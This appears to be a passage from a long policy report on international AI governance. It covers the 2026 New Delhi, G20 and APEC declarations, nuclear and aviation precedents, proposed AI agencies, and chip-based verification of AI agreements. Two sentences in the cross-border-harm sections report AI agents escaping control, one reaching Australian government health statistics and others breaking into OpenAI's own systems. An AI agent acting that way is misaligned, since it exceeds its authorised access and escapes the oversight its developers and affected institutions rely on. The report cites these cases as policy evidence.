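Görgen also notes that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on supply chains for AI and semiconductors, on 20 February. He takes this as a sign that India's real priority lay with Washington. That would give India a motive for a text the United States could accept, but it does not prove that India acted on that motive, since a host that wanted both American chips and a strong UN could have sought them separately.

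The UN took part in the New Delhi summit, whatever happened to the wording of the declaration. António Guterres spoke there and called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. The last endorser listed is the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. IFAD has its own governing body and cannot commit the rest of the UN, so its endorsement means little for the panel or the dialogue.

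Counts of the signatories vary slightly. The published list has 89 entries: 87 states, the EU and IFAD. A policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and a colleague who publishes as Danish, for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, gives 92 countries by March. Late additions probably explain most of the difference.

### Is dropping the UN the price of a wide signature?

The Paris statement named the UN's AI bodies, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. The New Delhi declaration omitted those bodies, and both countries signed, along with China and Russia. The comparison suggests that a host who wants everyone to sign may have to leave out the UN.

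The timing supports this in the case of the United States. The American government had voted against the panel's members in the General Assembly a week earlier, so it would have been odd for it to welcome the panel in New Delhi. India very likely wanted the American signature, and praising the UN bodies would have put that at risk.

But the two texts differ in much more than their treatment of the UN. The Paris "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" refers to gender equality, linguistic diversity and human rights. Before the summit, Transformer reported serious doubts that the Trump administration would sign. It attributed them to the focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability", and did not mention the UN as an obstacle. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation.

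Nearly all of that language is missing from the New Delhi declaration too. It does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity", "gender", "safety" or "risk". The host changed several things at once, and the American position changed at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison which change made the difference. Washington might have accepted a bland mention of the UN in an otherwise agreeable text, but nobody outside the negotiations knows, and the negotiators may not have tried to include one.

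There is little support for the idea that Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because of the UN. The British government said at the time that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security, which amounts to a complaint that the text did too little. Britain also had reasons to stay close to the new American administration, and these may have mattered more than its stated objections, but they give little reason to think it was objecting to the UN either.

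The growth in numbers is also weak evidence for the theory. About 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement and 87 endorsed the New Delhi one, but India worked hard to bring in developing countries, most of which want the UN to have a role. Leaving the UN out cannot have attracted them, and it nearly put Brazil off signing. The omission probably gained very few extra signatures, although one was from the United States, which has most of the world's computing power for AI.

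Naming the UN also does not always prevent wide agreement. All 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, and the resolution that created the panel and the dialogue passed without a vote six months after the United States had refused to sign in Paris. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the three most recent texts in the table all have American consent and do not name the UN. But three texts are not many, and there are other explanations for why the two from economic forums omit it.

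### What the United States asked of the G20

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and used it to argue against new institutions. On 1 September, as ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing a Reuters interview with a White House official, that the United States would urge the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, which is unusual for a meeting of governments.

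The request seems to cover national regulators as well as international ones, which makes it broader than opposition to the UN. It is also weaker in one respect, because a promise to create nothing new would not have affected the UN's panel and dialogue, which already existed. The promise would have mattered more for bodies that are still only proposed, such as an international inspectorate for frontier AI.

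The ministers did not explicitly adopt the request. They issued three texts on 2 September: a general statement, a set of principles for technology policy and a list of aims for AI skills. None of them promises to avoid creating new bodies, although a caption in The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg story, describes the principles as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI. The closest provisions in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) are milder. Governments aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on problems that existing law cannot adequately address. A government could set up an AI regulator and claim, with some justification, that it was following both provisions.

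A smaller change in wording points the same way. Before the meeting, GDN Online carried a Reuters report on the prepared remarks of Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted it. According to the remarks, countries that signed on would agree to "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations. The adopted principles use "focus" instead, which leaves more room for other regulation. The remarks may only have been a loose summary, so the difference is not necessarily a concession.

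The sentence that bears most directly on the UN appears in both the principles and the G20 ministers' general statement. In it, the ministers ask members to write their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in this field, while still allowing for international discussions. In New Delhi, governments had promised to work towards a shared understanding, with respect for sovereignty as a condition. In Chapel Hill, they put national policy first and left room for international talks. This wording is compatible with the UN dialogue, which consists of discussions, but much harder to reconcile with an international body that has power over national policy.

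All three texts refer to international cooperation, most of it voluntary. Where the ministers mention earlier work on AI, they cite the G20's own. The G20 (2026) skills text, for instance, acknowledges "the G20's prior work on AI, notably the G20 AI Principles". In the general statement, the ministers also affirmed that consumers will decide through market competition which AI models best meet their needs, which differs from having an international institution judge AI systems.

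It is not entirely clear which G20 members agreed to the principles. According to The Star, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that every member had endorsed them, and the US Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes him praising "a historic moment of unity". But the documents do not list signatories. They were issued in the name of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which would be accurate even if some members had not come. China's embassy had not confirmed beforehand whether China would attend.

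The leaders of the G20 meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and their declaration will carry more weight than the ministers' texts. It was still under negotiation in early December. In RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026), Marat Berdyev, the Russian ambassador responsible for the G20, described the draft as well advanced but still in dispute, particularly on trade. He did not mention AI. The Russian state agency also relayed media reports that the United States had not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which usually take part in G20 leaders' summits.

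The last leaders' declaration, G20 (2025), was adopted in Johannesburg in November 2025 at a summit that the United States boycotted, and it mentions "multilateral cooperation" in its opening paragraphs. If the phrase disappears in Miami, the obvious explanation will be the change of host and the return of the United States. If the leaders adopt the ministers' wording on sovereignty, the American position on AI will have advanced considerably, even without any promise about new bodies.

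### A Chinese host and the same silence

APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the complete Chinese version of the declaration from the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, does not mention the UN in any context. China hosted the summit and presents itself as a defender of the UN's role in AI, so one would expect the declaration to mention the UN if such omissions mainly reflected the host's attitude.

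In the official English translation, artificial intelligence appears only in the title of the APEC (2025) initiative on AI, which the leaders had adopted a year earlier in South Korea and now commended. Elsewhere, APEC (2026) uses the term "digital and emerging technologies". The Chinese version is slightly more direct. Where the English warns about the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies", the Chinese warns about the misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The leaders also issued a separate statement on technology and jobs, which leaves out the UN too. They assigned one of APEC's own working groups to carry it out and report on progress every year.

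The omission has two plausible explanations, and both could be true. APEC decides by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any reference to the UN, and China may have preferred a successful summit to a dispute over one clause. APEC is also an economic forum that describes its work as voluntary and non-binding, and it has no particular need to mention the UN when it discusses jobs or supply chains.

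A precedent from trade makes the first explanation somewhat more likely. The 2025 APEC leaders' declaration left out multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, both of which were in the previous year's text. GDN Online, carrying Reuters, reported that analysts saw Washington's views in the change. This is better evidence of removal than anything known about New Delhi, because one can compare two consecutive texts from the same forum. The Shenzhen text also leaves out the World Trade Organization. If governments no longer name the main trade organisation in a declaration about trade, the absence of the UN from a few paragraphs on technology may have little to do with AI.

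### Whether the omission matters

Critics of the New Delhi text mostly accept that it could not have been binding, but they worry about its effect on the UN's standing. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), calls the omission of the panel and dialogue "particularly striking", since the UN intends them to be its central venues for AI. Komaitis sees the omission as a sign that several processes are developing side by side and may never connect. Marília Maciel makes a related argument, summarised in Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, that governments sidelined the UN's work on evidence just when they needed reliable data on AI's effects on jobs and education.

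The summit could not give the UN central responsibility for AI governance or take it away, and the declaration does not assign that responsibility to anyone else. Görgen therefore overstates the declaration's effect in writing in CircleID that it strips the UN of this role.

Görgen makes a better argument in the same article about the kind of cooperation that governments chose to name. The New Delhi text refers twice to "multistakeholder" cooperation, in which companies and other groups sit alongside states, and never to multilateral cooperation among states. Görgen compares this with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Görgen says ICANN first promised openness to everyone but ended up serving large American companies. A poor country is at least formally equal in a body where each state has one vote, whereas influence in a forum open to all depends more on money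 and expertise. Frontier AI needs far more of both than domain names did. Even if Görgen's account of ICANN is wrong, this could explain why a government without an AI industry might prefer the word "multilateral".

Others argue that the panel and the dialogue don't need the endorsement of a summit whose host chooses who attends, because they rest on a General Assembly resolution. The South Centre brief cites that mandate and presents the UN process as the most viable way to put the summit's aims into practice. Narayanan and Danish also disagree with the critics about the summit itself, which they describe as "clearly linked" to the UN's work and credit with drawing attention to both bodies. They can only mean the speeches and sessions, because the declaration contains no such link, but they have a point that a summit consists of more than its final text.

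Later events mostly favour this second view. The New Delhi declaration's silence does not seem to have kept states away from the UN dialogue in Geneva five months later, to which 163 sent delegations, and the panel published its first report on time. The Paris statement did name both bodies, but one former official of the British AI Safety Institute still told Transformer that the draft amounted to "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Governments created the bodies later that year, but they had already promised to do so in the Global Digital Compact, so it is hard to see what the Paris endorsement added.

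The critics have a stronger case about later negotiations. Diplomats like to reuse wording that governments have already accepted, because nobody has to defend it again. Stan makes this point about the G20. It cannot compel anyone, but national governments cite its language when they act at home.

Summit declarations from late 2026 seem to reuse wording. In Chapel Hill in September, ministers wrote of "prosperity and opportunity for all our peoples" and of measures to "support the growth of local innovation ecosystems". Both phrases appear eleven weeks later in the Shenzhen declaration, which had a different host and a partly different membership, though both declarations may have drawn on an older document. These phrases are harmless. The Shenzhen declaration omits the Chapel Hill sentence on national sovereignty, which is the one that could limit the UN.

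The New Delhi declaration will be of little use to a diplomat who wants to end the UN dialogue. If the diplomat argues at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, that 87 states left the process out of a 2026 text, others can reply that most of those states went to Geneva anyway. The Chapel Hill sentence would be more useful, because in it ministers took the position that members should make their own policies, while only allowing international discussions. A government that opposes any UN role beyond discussion can quote that sentence to every G20 member that agreed to it.

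## Earlier international bodies proposed as models for AI

In other fields, governments have gone well beyond the discussions that the Chapel Hill texts allow for AI. Many proposals for AI borrow from one of four arrangements: the climate panel (IPCC), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

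| Arrangement | Beginnings | What it can require | What it cannot do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Two UN bodies created it in 1988 | Nothing | Tell a government what to do about the climate | Governments, voluntarily; the authors work unpaid |
| ICAO | A 1944 treaty; it opened in 1947 | Members must follow its standards or report where they differ | Ground an aircraft or close a country's airspace | Members, in assessed shares |
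| Montreal Protocol | A 1987 treaty, in force since 1989 | Members must phase out listed chemicals and restrict trade in them with non-members | Send its own inspectors into factories | Members; the richer ones also help poorer ones to switch |
| IAEA | A 1956 treaty, in force since 1957 | Inspections that a state has agreed to accept | Enter without consent, or punish a violation | Members, in assessed shares, plus voluntary payments for technical aid |

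### Evidence, standards and trade limits

Governments find the IPCC easy to accept because it places no obligations on them. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers for one recent report. Government delegates review a summary line by line, but they can only make changes that agree with the scientists' underlying report.

A government that has approved a text in this way cannot easily disown it. After the first IPCC report in 1990, governments negotiated a climate convention, and more than 150 of them signed it in 1992. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now roughly 60% higher than in 1990. The reviewers also miss errors. The IPCC warned in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and it did not admit until 2010 that the evidence for this date was poor.

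ICAO writes technical standards for matters such as pilot licences and runways, and audits how well each government supervises its own airlines. Other governments decide how to respond to a bad audit. In 2015 ICAO published a warning about Thailand's supervision but imposed no penalty itself. Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand had to recertify its airlines before ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

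The system works badly when the national regulator is at fault. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing, and other countries had relied on the American certificate. ICAO could not ground the aircraft, so national authorities did it one by one, and China's acted before America's.

The Montreal Protocol imposes firmer duties. Its members must phase out CFCs, once used in refrigerators and spray cans, and similar chemicals. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with non-members, so each country that joined left those outside with fewer suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time to comply and support from a fund that has paid out several billion dollars. Every UN member has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol lists.

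At least one serious violation still occurred. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, rose by about a quarter, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The researchers could trace the gas because it spreads through the atmosphere, where distant monitoring stations can measure it, but secret AI training leaves no such trace in the air.

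### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government considered giving them up to an international body. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of experts for a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had the most influence on the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the experts did not think inspections would be enough. They wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to own the world's supply of bomb material and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed.

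President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who made the plan tougher. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, with no veto in the Security Council, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then backed out, having given up very little.

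Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. They would discuss how to check compliance only after that, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Only the United States had any bombs, so it alone would have had to disarm. It would have taken the first risk under this plan, as the Soviet Union would have under the American one.

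Negotiators spent much of their time arguing about the veto, although Zaidi and Dafoe think the dispute probably had no strategic value. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules were. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it had failed by early 1947.

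*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, is that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

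But fairer terms would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He did approve a proposal in November 1946 for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean Soviet leaders thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe find that the administration had lost hope of agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda.

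### What the strongest states gained from the IAEA

President Eisenhower tried again in December 1953, when both superpowers had bombs. He proposed an agency whose chief purpose, according to Fischer in *Looking back*, was to reverse the arms race by drawing down both countries' stocks of bomb material. When the agency opened in 1957, neither this nor any of his three other main aims was likely to be achieved soon. Its remaining task was to help countries use nuclear technology peacefully and check that they did not use that help for military purposes.

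Both superpowers could support this much. They and ten other countries presented the draft statute, according to the IAEA, and 81 nations approved it unanimously in October 1956, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016). In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) thought the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded. But the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* recounts that developing countries feared the inspection system would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots".

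They had good reason to worry, because the superpowers kept their arsenals while the inspections fell mainly on others. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little, and they gained a way to discourage new nuclear powers and could export reactors with less risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this bargain explicit. Members without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian technology and a vague promise of disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

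The IAEA has caught some violations and missed others. In 1992 its inspectors took samples in North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency could not make North Korea stop, and the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA failed worse in Iraq, where inspectors regularly visited declared sites in the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but a state can decline to sign it.

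The strongest states also had something to gain from the other three arrangements, or little to lose. The IPCC costs them almost nothing. In 1944 the United States had a large fleet of long-range aircraft and needed permission to land them abroad. When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, the American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and was well placed to sell the substitutes.

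It is less clear what the United States and China would gain from an AI agency. They might well accept one that kept dangerous models from terrorists and other countries, because that would repeat the nuclear bargain. But most frontier developers are in those two countries, so an agency that exempted them would miss the systems that most worry its supporters. Inspecting those developers would require a concession from both countries that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union made when they helped found the IAEA.

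A powerful state can also decline to join an international body. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, and the organisation functioned without it because Soviet airliners mostly flew at home or to friendly countries. A standards body for frontier AI that lacked the United States would have a much larger gap in its coverage, since people almost everywhere use American models.

### Proposals for an AI agency

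In 2023, shortly before the first AI summit, Ho and colleagues outlined four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess evidence as the IPCC does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop AI systems for countries that lack them, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Three years later, the UN's scientific panel is the closest match to the proposed commission. Ho and colleagues doubted that a body with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively, and suggested that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

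The same year, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out a standards body in more detail. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each government regulates its own developers, and the organisation checks whether its rules and supervision meet the standards.
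3. Certified countries refuse imports of goods that use AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chain. They can also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.
4. After some lead time, a country must write these trade limits into its own law to keep its certificate.

In most international agreements, governments have to act together to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the job to others. Under the last step of this plan, national laws would impose the penalty automatically unless governments acted together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues also wanted national regulators to deal with the companies, because states with frontier developers would worry about leaks if foreign inspectors came in.

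The trade penalty would work well against a small country. Japan could restrict Thai airlines with little harm to its own economy, but American AI may soon be used in the supply chain of most goods. If the United States stayed uncertified, other members would have to ban a large part of their imports or ignore the rule. The plan therefore needs either the United States to join early or a group of members whose combined market is too large for American companies to give up. The Boeing case suggests a second weakness, which is that a country's certificate is only as reliable as its regulator, and a regulator may depend on the developer's own engineers.

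More recent proposals put more weight on inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes Robinson's 2025 plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the UN would convene. The United States and China would start negotiating immediately, and a first version of the agency would be in place by 2028. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents, because they combine legal duties with technical inspections.

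*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common objections to copying the IAEA: that governments disagree about the risk, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself has failed. On the first, it describes remarkable agreement among the key states that frontier AI could threaten national security. It also notes that the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They later became far more intrusive, and 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to the agency. An AI agency could also start small, though it might not have decades to grow.

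In Hatz's review, most of the studies that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many authors prefer to combine parts of several institutions. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Where the comparisons break down

IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of bomb material, but AI capabilities have no physical equivalent to inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that an IAEA for AI that does not solve this problem would copy the institution's form without its "epistemic foundation", its way of knowing whether a state has complied. The IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material, so it can notice when some goes missing, whereas stealing a trained AI model can leave the original file in place. Running the stolen model also takes far less computing power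 than training it did.

Governments controlled nuclear research in the 1940s, while private companies do most frontier AI development now. This difference matters even for a scientific panel like the IPCC, the mildest of the proposed models. Climate scientists have a large public literature and do not depend on oil companies for temperature records, whereas researchers who assess frontier AI depend much more on its developers. An AI agency would also need to hire people who understand frontier systems, many of whom work for those companies.

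Governments are wary of letting inspectors examine technology that has both civilian and military uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany eventually accepted inspections, and a visit to a civilian reactor revealed little about the rest of its economy or its army. A large data centre, by contrast, may serve a bank, a drug company and a defence ministry on the same day, so an inspector who could see everything its chips were doing would also learn about those customers' work.

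AI also changes faster than treaties do. CFC-11 is the same molecule that governments restricted in 1987, but a limit on AI has to be adjustable. Many proposals base the limit on the total number of calculations in a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. If supporters of such rules differ this much, governments will probably find it hard to agree on a number, and they would then have to keep lowering it as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

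### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Most proposed solutions focus on chips, because frontier AI still needs large numbers of them and they are physical objects that are hard to make. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need.

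Many governments resent the concentration of computing power, but it would make an inspector's job easier. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to ITU figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three tasks:

- Watch the chips in declared data centres, so that nobody uses them for forbidden training.
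- Follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre.
- Find the existing chips that nobody has declared.

They consider declared data centres manageable, since inspectors who are still unsure about a site can insist that its operator switch off the power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise find that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical inspections can often replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible today, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, with surprise visits and destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

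*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device meant to let auditors check a data centre's traffic while protecting its secrets. The device would tap every cable between the data centre and the outside world and record a short digital fingerprint of all the data that passes, but not the data themselves. An auditor could later pick some fingerprints and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If the operator sent altered data, the fingerprints would not match. The design uses simple optical parts where possible, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The device is still only a design, but the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

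Undeclared chips are the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have known owners too, but about a million might not. Knowing who owns the chips also does not always reveal where they are.

Satellites can help to find them if the data centre is large. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size by the number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, that would give the same computing power:

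| Size in H100 chips | What an observer could see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of its size; power use of about 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those of a hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the results rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined owner could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

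The limit of about 10,000 chips matters more as AI becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues reported in 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips fell at that pace, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Inspectors could still watch the newest and largest training runs, but they would gradually lose the ability to stop others from repeating older ones. Inspections would therefore give governments a few years to prepare for each dangerous capability, for example by repairing vulnerable software, but only if governments knew which capabilities to expect.

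Secret research could shorten the delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that inspectors would very likely know about all large clusters under an agreement, while a violator might keep a small data centre hidden. Researchers there could look for more efficient training methods. Inspectors who reviewed the code on declared chips could stop anyone from using a forbidden method on those chips, but they could not stop researchers from discovering it or using it at the hidden site.

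The technical studies contain much less about what would happen after an inspector found a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude from their analysis both the response to a violation and how the United States and China would check each other. The IAEA reports serious violations to the Security Council. If an AI agency did the same, the United States or China could veto any response, and negotiators would again face the dispute over the veto that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

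## The case for a UN role

Supporters of a UN role mostly rest their case on something other than enforcement: which countries the rules would cover and who would help to write them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence came closest to making the whole argument in 2024. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can do serious harm across borders.
2. A state that acts alone, or in a race with a rival, will take too little care, because other countries bear part of the cost of an accident.
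3. Rules that cover only some states leave gaps, and risky work can move into them.
4. People whom a technology affects should have a say in its rules.
5. Only a universal body, one open to every state, can provide both the coverage and the say.

Someone who accepts the first three points could still prefer an agreement among the few states where frontier developers work. The case for the UN in particular depends heavily on the last two.

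### Premise 1: serious harms cross borders

Attacks are the clearest example of a harm that a country can't prevent by regulating only its own AI developers. Stricter rules for Australian developers would not have kept an OpenAI agent out of the Australian government's health statistics, because OpenAI is American.

Exported products can also do harm. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and developers' safeguards may not fit the ways people misuse AI elsewhere. The panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. The swindler and the victim may live in the same town, but the model with the weak safeguards was trained on another continent. Oweke adds the risk to foreigners when European authorities use AI in border and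 asylum systems, for instance to judge whether an applicant is credible. A mistake could send someone back to persecution.

Governments can keep many faulty products out on their own, and the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But import rules do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer cannot see who uses such a model, withdraw it or intervene when somebody misuses it. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, according to Hugging Face figures in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

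The premise is therefore true of attacks and of models that anyone can copy but only partly true of ordinary products, which is enough for the rest of the argument.

### Premise 2: states will take too little care

Suppose a safety measure would cost a country $60 million a year and prevent $100 million in expected accident losses, $30 million of them at home and $70 million abroad. The measure is worth its cost to the world as a whole, but a government that counts only losses at home will not pay for it.

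Ho and colleagues pointed out that a race makes caution a greater disadvantage, and both governments may be less careful than either would be if it could trust the other. The Advisory Body thought that without an inclusive global framework, governments and companies "might be tempted to cut corners". It presented this as a reasonable expectation, not as a record of cases.

A government has less reason to neglect safety when more of the harm would fall at home. If $80 million of the losses in the example were domestic, the government would pay for the measure without any treaty. Countries with frontier developers also have many computers that could be attacked, and OpenAI's escaped agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems.

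The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a worldwide catastrophe harmed everyone equally, an American government that considered only Americans would undervalue prevention by a factor of about 25. But even 4% of the harm would be among the worst events in American history, and a government that expected it would have strong reason to act. Some of what looks like indifference to foreigners may therefore be doubt about the risk. Better evidence can reduce that doubt, which is an argument for a scientific panel, but it helps much less with an AI race, where each side needs to know what the other is doing.

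The panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds. But the developers set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them, so other countries cannot tell whether these precautions are enough.

### Premise 3: partial rules leave gaps

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how risky a gap could be. Suppose ten countries develop AI, and each independently has a 2% chance of a serious accident per year. The chance of at least one accident in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%.

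- If eight countries adopt rules that cut their own risk to 0.5%, the total falls to 7.7%.
- If all ten adopt the rules, it falls to 4.9%.
- If eight adopt the rules and risky work moves to the other two, tripling their risk to 6% each, the total is 15.1%.

The first eight countries provide most of the benefit if no danger moves to countries outside the rules, but most of that benefit disappears if the risk in those countries triples. Tripling is a harsh assumption, though, and rules that let some danger move are usually still better than none. The rules cut risk by 1.5 percentage points in each of the eight countries, 12 in all, and tripling adds 8 back elsewhere. The eight would be worse off than with no rules only if the risk in each outsider rose above about 7.8%, which would mean that nearly all the danger had moved.

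The largest AI projects cannot move easily. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and needed as much power as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Smaller jobs are easier to move, such as stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, which takes far less equipment than developing the model did.

The assumption of equal risk is the least realistic part of the calculation, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the panel's figures and China has 15%. Suppose instead that each country's risk is proportional to its computing power, and the starting total is still 18.3%. The United States then has a 14% chance of an accident each year, China has 3%, and the other eight countries have 2% between them. As before, rules cut a country's risk to a quarter of what it was.

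| Countries that adopt the rules | Total risk if all ten are equally risky | Total risk if it follows computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 18% |
| All except the US and China | 7.7% | 17% |
| Only the US and China | 15.8% | 6% |
| All ten | 4.9% | 5% |

With risk concentrated in this way, an agreement between the United States and China alone would achieve nearly all of the possible reduction in risk. Adding every other country would lower the risk by only about one more percentage point. Eight countries acting without those two would achieve almost nothing, and if every country except the United States joined, the total risk would still be 15%.

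Computing power is a crude measure of danger, because a reckless laboratory with a few thousand chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with a hundred thousand. But chips outside the two leading countries would have to be nine times as dangerous, on average, to pose the same total risk as the chips inside them.

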